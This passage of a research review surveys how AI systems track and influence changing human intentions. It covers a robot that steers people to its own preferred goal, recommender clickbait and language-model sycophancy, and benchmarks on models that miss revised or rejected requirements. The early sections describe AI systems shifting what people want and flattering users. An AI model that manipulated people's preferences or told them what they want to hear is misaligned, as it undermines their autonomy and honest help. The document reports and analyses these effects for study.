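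The robot's model of the person included their adaptability, α, which was the chance that they would switch to the goal the robot seemed to be pursuing. The robot inferred α and the person's current goal together, so it came to see someone who kept pulling towards their own bottle as both stubborn and sure of their choice. Reaching the robot's preferred bottle earned 11 points and reaching the other earned 10, with a penalty of up to 0.32 points for each step of apparent disagreement. The robot therefore resisted only if the person was likely to give way within about three steps, and otherwise complied.

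Each person did the task three times with one of three robots: one that adapted, one that followed the person's lead, and one that always went to its own preferred bottle. Of the 16 people who worked with the adaptive robot, 12 went for the robot's preferred bottle at least once, and nine did so in the final trial. Only two of the 17 people whose robot followed their lead changed goals. People trusted the adaptive robot more than the one that always went to its own bottle, rating the adaptive robot 3.94 out of 5. Nikolaidis and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the adaptive robot and the one that followed.

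This is good evidence that a robot can change which option people pursue, and that they may not trust it less for doing so. It is weaker evidence that a robot can change what they value. People had little reason to care which bottle went first, and the researchers had told them that the robot had "a mind of its own". Some may have given way only because the arm was already moving. The researchers also designed the robot to guide people, so the experiment doesn't show that a system would discover how to influence people on its own.

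Carroll and colleagues point to clickbait from recommenders and sycophancy from language models, which tend to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers have documented both, and the dynamic-reward model would predict both from training on clicks or ratings. But both can also arise when people's values stay the same, since a reader can click on a misleading headline, or a rater can prefer a flattering answer, without wanting anything new. Showing a lasting change would require comparing people who used the system with similar people who didn't, because tastes also change on their own. YouTube's experience with longer horizons supports the claim that the horizon affects clickbait. When Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024, it was still an open question whether recommenders in use had also learned harmful long-term strategies.

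### Influence that people would welcome

A helper that never changed what anyone wanted would be bad at helping a beginner learn to cook. In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong imagines someone who feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. Most people wouldn't mind an AI gently arguing that this person should try one, but they would object to it forcing heroin on someone, even though that person might also ask for more afterwards. They would also object to an AI that kept people from ever learning anything that might change their tastes.

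Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI personal trainer. While tired, she doesn't want the trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once energised, she is glad of the nudges and would want them even at times when her tired self would not. Her rewards and transitions are identical to Bob's, so if nudging Diana is right and converting Bob is wrong, no objective calculated only from those rewards and transitions can give the right answer in both cases.

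A designer has to add information about how the change comes about, including whether the AI told the truth, whether the person could easily say no, and whether they asked for this kind of help. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score changes in values directly, so that people can state which kinds of influence they would accept. A cook could then ask a helper to teach them to enjoy bitter greens, and still object if it hid the lettuce to make stew look more appealing.

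## How well language-model assistants follow changing intent

An assistant built on a language model reads a conversation and writes the next reply, so it has to work out the person's current intent and act on it in a single step. It has no list of candidate goals, no stated probability for each goal and no separate reward functions. Some of the systems described earlier instead use a language model to supply likelihoods and leave the rest of the belief update to ordinary code.

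People can ask a language-model assistant for an omelette even if no designer listed omelettes as a possible goal, and they can tell it when their plans change. But the model's main record of what a person wants is the conversation, where an abandoned request remains alongside the one that replaced it. Researchers can't read the model's belief directly, as they could with a Bayesian filter, so they mostly judge it by the model's answers.

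### Learning preferences over several rounds

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with an exact Bayesian learner. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated traveller, then learns which one the traveller chose. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, the traveller has a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference, which gives 624 possible travellers, excluding the one with no preferences at all. After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights.

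The Bayesian learner started by treating all 624 travellers as equally likely. It picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for random guessing. The best of eight language models released in 2024 and 2025 went from 45% to 58%, and five of the eight improved by three percentage points or less. People playing the assistant went from 39% to 47%. Neither prompting the models to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds made a meaningful difference. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), two of the researchers, explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

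Qiu and colleagues then trained two versions of three of the smaller models, one on conversations in which the assistant always recommended the right flight and one on conversations in which the Bayesian learner made the recommendations. The table shows the final accuracy of one of these models, Gemma 2 9B, which had no training on the hotel or shopping tasks. The other two models showed the same ranking on every task.

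| Task | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on the Bayesian learner's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The Bayesian learner's early guesses are often wrong, but training on them worked better than training on the right answers, probably because the guesses follow from what the traveller has done so far. In the first round, the conversation doesn't contain enough information to work out the right answer, so a model trained on right answers learns to commit before the evidence supports a choice.

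In another test, 500 recruited people chose flights. The trained models still improved from round to round, but they were less accurate than with simulated travellers because people's choices often contradicted their stated preferences. The models that learned from the Bayesian learner did better with these people than the Bayesian learner itself.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, found estimates of the traveller's preferences in the middle layers of the Bayesian-trained Gemma. When they altered these estimates, the recommendations usually changed as Bayes' rule would require. The model trained on right answers contained less accurate estimates, and altering them had little consistent effect on its recommendations. The researchers conclude that the Bayesian-trained model acts about as well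 as the quality of its beliefs allows, but is still "not a genuine Bayesian decision maker".

In both studies, the traveller's preferences stayed the same throughout. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that shuffling the earlier rounds hardly affected the trained model's accuracy, and they count this as a strength. That is right for a fixed preference, but if the preference changes, the latest choices should count most. The teacher in effect used a switch probability of zero. A designer could instead generate the training conversations with a switching filter, which would show the model when to discount old choices.

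### Revealing, revising and switching

Language models do worse when the details of a task arrive gradually, even if the goal stays fixed and the person states it in words. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. For example, the user might first ask how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, then say that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, and later that two melt every 15 minutes. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from 90% when models received the full instruction at once to 65% when they received it in pieces.

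The models tended to fill gaps with assumptions, give a complete answer too early and then rely on it. A kitchen helper would make the same mistake if it started cooking the most likely dish after one clue and never reconsidered. In their best runs, the models did almost as well as before, but their results varied much more between runs.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, added real changes of intent. Their simulated user can do three things:

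- Reveal a detail, such as being vegan after asking for a restaurant in New York.
- Revise a detail, such as changing New York to Brooklyn.
- Switch to a related task, such as booking a table instead of finding a restaurant.

To score the results automatically, the researchers used a problem with a known answer as the user's final request and invented earlier messages that led up to it. Each conversation included two changes of each kind.

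| Task | Number of problems | GPT 5.5, asked directly | GPT 5.5, after six changes | Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked directly | Gemini 3.1 Pro, after six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 200 | 99.0% | 80.5% | 98.0% | 82.0% |
| Database queries | 100 | 80% | 71% | 75% | 72% |
| Research questions | 100 | 65% | 57% | 51% | 40% |
| Software repairs | 50 | 86% | 80% | 86% | 84% |

GPT 5.5's drop on software repairs was three problems out of 50, which could easily be chance. Three other models, including GPT 5.1, fell to zero on these repairs. Tack and colleagues report that agents such as GPT 5.1 used all 100 tool calls allowed per message, mostly to search the code, so a score of zero doesn't show that a model lost track of what the user wanted. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76%, but the researchers had given it 200 calls.

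In mathematics, task switches reduced accuracy more than revealed or revised details did. GPT 5.5 scored 96% when the user only revealed details, 97% when the user only revised them, and 87.5% when the user only switched tasks. When asked to state the user's current intent, GPT 5.1 was right 96% of the time after two revisions but 82% after two switches.

A switch is like a partial replacement in the kitchen, where the chopped carrots still matter but the beef does not, so the assistant has to work out which earlier details carry over. Some of these conversations may be ambiguous because the user mentions only what is new. All nine models scored between 73.5% and 83% on the mathematics conversations but differed widely on the other tasks. Ambiguity in some of the mathematics problems could explain this narrow range. However, the researchers used automatic checks to remove conversations in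 which the invented details would change the final answer.

### Requirements that no longer apply

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces IntentFlux, a benchmark that tests whether outdated requirements affect the final result. It represents the user's intent as a set of requirements, which the user can add, delete or replace. Some requirements later change value, such as the choice of programming language. Others are decoys, which the user introduces and later withdraws. The researchers kept a decoy only if obeying it would change the score.

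The study tested eight models on 125 tasks in areas such as coding, mathematics and summarising. The table shows the share of tasks on which four of the models earned full credit.

| Model | Final task stated directly | Few revisions | More revisions | Most revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
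| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

All eight models scored between 0.58 and 0.64 when the user stated the final task directly, and between 0.18 and 0.26 in the hardest conversations. The first range looks low partly because 42 of the tasks involve writing descriptions or summaries, where full credit is almost impossible to get. Gemini 3.5 Flash never got full credit on these. On the other 83 tasks, it succeeded 79 times when the user stated the task directly and 33 times after the most revisions.

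The hardest conversations were also long, averaging 37 turns in a larger trial with the same settings, although the user replaced or withdrew only about five requirements in each. To test the effect of length, Zhang and colleagues had the user state the final task in the first message and then keep confirming that nothing had changed, until the conversation had as many turns as the version with revisions. Counting partial credit, Qwen3.5-122B averaged 0.734 in these conversations, 0.778 when the task came in a single message, and 0.469 in the conversations with revisions.

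Length alone therefore explains little of the loss. But revisions may not explain all the rest, because the model also receives every requirement at the start in the control. Laban and colleagues found that revealing requirements gradually can hurt performance a lot even if none of them change. School mathematics was an exception to the overall pattern. Its score fell from 0.952 to 0.667 in the long conversations without revisions, and revisions lowered it no further.

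### Proposals that the user rejects

Sometimes a user only considers a change and then decides against it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested this with Intent-Eval, a set of 414 tasks in coding, mathematics, database queries and the use of software tools. In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, and the model has to work out the total. The conversation comes in four versions:

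- The user gives the details one at a time, and the answer is $300.
- The user also asks two questions about how the number of bags matters. The answer is still $300.
- The user suggests changing the order to two bags and then accepts the change, so the answer becomes $150.
- The user makes the same suggestion and then rejects it, so the answer is $300 again.

The next table gives the average accuracy over all 414 tasks.

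| | Details only | Extra questions | Proposal accepted | Proposal rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight models | 55.4% | 51.0% | 49.9% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 63.0% | 60.9% | 59.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.1% | 54.1% | 62.1% | 58.2% |

On average, a rejected proposal lowered accuracy by 8.1 points and an accepted one by 5.6, even though rejecting a proposal leaves the task unchanged. More than half of the 8.1-point drop may come from the conversation being two messages longer, since harmless questions lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse after the harmless questions than after a rejected proposal, mainly because of its coding results.

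The clearest evidence that the proposal itself lowers scores comes from a version with no extra turns. The models averaged 91.7% when a single message contained the whole task, but 84.2% when that message also ended with a proposal and its rejection.

### Treating what was mentioned as still in force

Chen and colleagues suggest that models confuse what someone has mentioned with what is still in effect. They looked at tasks that a model got right in the plain version but wrong after a proposal. The rejected value appeared in 60% of the new errors after a rejection, and the superseded value appeared in 31% of those after an acceptance. In one case, a worker earned $0.80 per task, and the user suggested $0.90 but then said the revision didn't work. GPT-5.6-Luna still used $0.90. The rejected or superseded value may not have caused every error in which it appeared, because the check also counted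 values that appeared only in explanations or code comments.

An observer that assumes a person's goal never changes will stay almost certain of goal A after seeing ten actions towards it, even if the person has since started on B. A language model makes a similar mistake when it keeps using a requirement the user has replaced, such as calculating with four bags after the user has switched to two.

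A rejected proposal is more recent than the requirement that still stands, so faster forgetting, which helps a switching filter notice a change, would make an assistant more likely to follow the proposal by mistake. The assistant has to interpret the rejection correctly. Suppose a Bayesian helper hears a proposal for two bags instead of four and considers both equally likely. If the user would say "ignore that" with probability 0.9 when wanting four bags and 0.02 when wanting two, hearing it raises the helper's belief in four bags to 0.98. Further rejected proposals should not reduce accuracy. But in tests of four language models, four rejected proposals about the same requirement lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, compared with 8.1 points for four exchanges containing harmless questions.

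A model that gives an outdated answer can still contain the correct information. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) could often recover the updated value from the internal activity of open models while the models were answering with the old one. Tests on two families of models suggest that attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier part of the text affects the next word, favoured the old value. Such a model is more like a helper that has the right belief but still acts on its old reward function than like a filter with the wrong belief.

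### Keeping a list of current requirements

If outdated text causes the errors, one remedy is to list the requirements that currently apply. Zhang and colleagues built StateForge, which does this without extra training. After each user message, a tracker model updates the list. When the user withdraws or replaces a requirement, the tracker deletes it, along with any conclusions that depended on it. The system then places the list just before the user's latest message, so the main model receives it alongside the full conversation.

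They tested StateForge with Qwen3.5-122B on conversations of medium difficulty:

| What the main model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.367 |
| Conversation shortened by existing summarising tools | 0.354 and 0.392 |
| Conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| Conversation and a correct list | 0.549 |
| Final task in a single message | 0.778 |

StateForge recovered about a quarter of the loss. Summarising the conversation hardly helped, probably because a summary can keep both the old and new requirements without making clear which applies. Even a correct list recovered less than half of the loss while the old conversation remained in the model's context. Tack and colleagues also found only a partial recovery when they restated the user's full intent in every message. On database conversations with task switches, this raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%,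 compared with 80% for a direct request.

The benefit may not depend on StateForge's particular design. In a second run, the researchers compared it with two simpler recaps that used the same amount of computation. StateForge scored 0.428, and the recaps 0.403 and 0.441. These differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

These results suggest giving a correct list to a model that hasn't seen the conversation, which is essentially the single-message condition. But the model could then no longer check the user's original words, so any mistake in the list would be permanent. Asking the user to confirm the list would catch some mistakes.

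A model with 9 billion parameters tracked requirements about as well as one with 122 billion, though one with 2 billion did much worse. The researchers also trained a 35-billion-parameter model to update the requirements in its own reasoning, without a separate tracker. Its score on conversations with revisions rose from 0.296 to 0.461, while its score on directly stated tasks fell slightly, from 0.745 to 0.718.

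### Training on the task that remains in force

Intent-OPSD, the training method that Chen and colleagues propose, uses two copies of the same model. The teacher copy sees one message with the complete task as it stands after the user's decision. The student copy sees the whole conversation, including the rejected or superseded material. Training proceeds in four steps:

1. The student writes a final answer based on the conversation.
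2. At each point in that answer, both copies assign probabilities to the next word.
3. Training adjusts the student so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's.
4. The updated student has new conversations, and the process repeats.

The teacher's message specifies four bags if the user rejects the change to two, and two bags if the user accepts it. This message states the task more clearly than the student's input does, but it contains no information that the student couldn't find in the conversation. This avoids the problem with training on right answers in the flight task, where the first answer depended on preferences that the traveller had not yet shown.

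The researchers tested the method on four models and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the student to copy the teacher's complete answers.

| Version of the conversation | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 46.1% | 55.6% | 59.4% |
| Extra questions | 42.7% | 51.8% | 55.6% |
| Proposal accepted | 41.0% | 43.0% | 50.9% |
| Proposal rejected | 31.5% | 39.1% | 38.6% |

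Intent-OPSD raised average accuracy by 10.8 points, but these four models average about 85% when they receive the original task in one message. The method was particularly helpful for accepted changes but did no better than ordinary fine-tuning for rejected proposals. The gains were largest in using software tools, where choosing the right value can be enough to fix an answer, and smallest in coding, where a program can fail for many other reasons.

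The training data came from scripts, so the researchers always knew which requirements still applied. To train on real conversations, someone would first have to infer this from what people said, which is the problem the method is meant to solve.

### What scripted users cannot show

Apart from the 500 people who chose flights, the users in these tests were simulated, and their scripts make some parts of the problem easier. The simulated user in Tack and colleagues' test announces a revision with a phrase such as "Wait, I need to correct that". A cook who silently gives up on a salad provides no such signal. The scripts also fix the final task before the conversation begins, so the tests can show whether a model follows a revision, but not whether it can help someone who is still deciding or whether its replies change what a person wants.

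Scripts may make other parts harder, because a real person who saw an answer based on the wrong number of bags would probably object and might restate the whole request. When Zhang and colleagues' simulated user restated the final task at the end of a conversation, the loss from revisions disappeared in one set of tests with software tools. Laban and colleagues argue that their simulation probably understates the difficulty of real conversations, because its users always supply enough information and rarely wander off the subject. Both effects are plausible, so the benchmark scores are a poor guide to how often assistants fail in everyday use. Recordings of real conversations would help. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of where agents and developers became misaligned in 20,574 real coding sessions.

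In some newer simulations, the user responds to what the assistant does. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who can correct the model, supply missing information or point out a contradiction. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, each passed between 43% and 60% of 490 scenarios. They did well when they only had to keep track of several requirements, but were much less reliable in the "Goal Shift" category.

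That name is slightly misleading. In these scenarios, the user moves on to practical details while an important decision is still unresolved, and the model has to detect that the plan no longer makes sense. A model can therefore fail by carrying out the latest request too faithfully. Human reviewers accepted 87 of the 100 scenarios they checked as sound in every respect, so some of the failures may come from flaws in the test.

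These benchmarks do not include the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so it is unclear how much of the problem newer models have solved. Tack and colleagues found uneven progress across OpenAI's GPT 5.1, 5.2 and 5.5. Accuracy after six changes rose from 34% to 50% to 57% on research questions, and from zero to 62% to 80% on software repairs. In school mathematics, accuracy was 82%, 83% and 80.5%, although all three models solved at least 98% of the same problems when asked directly.
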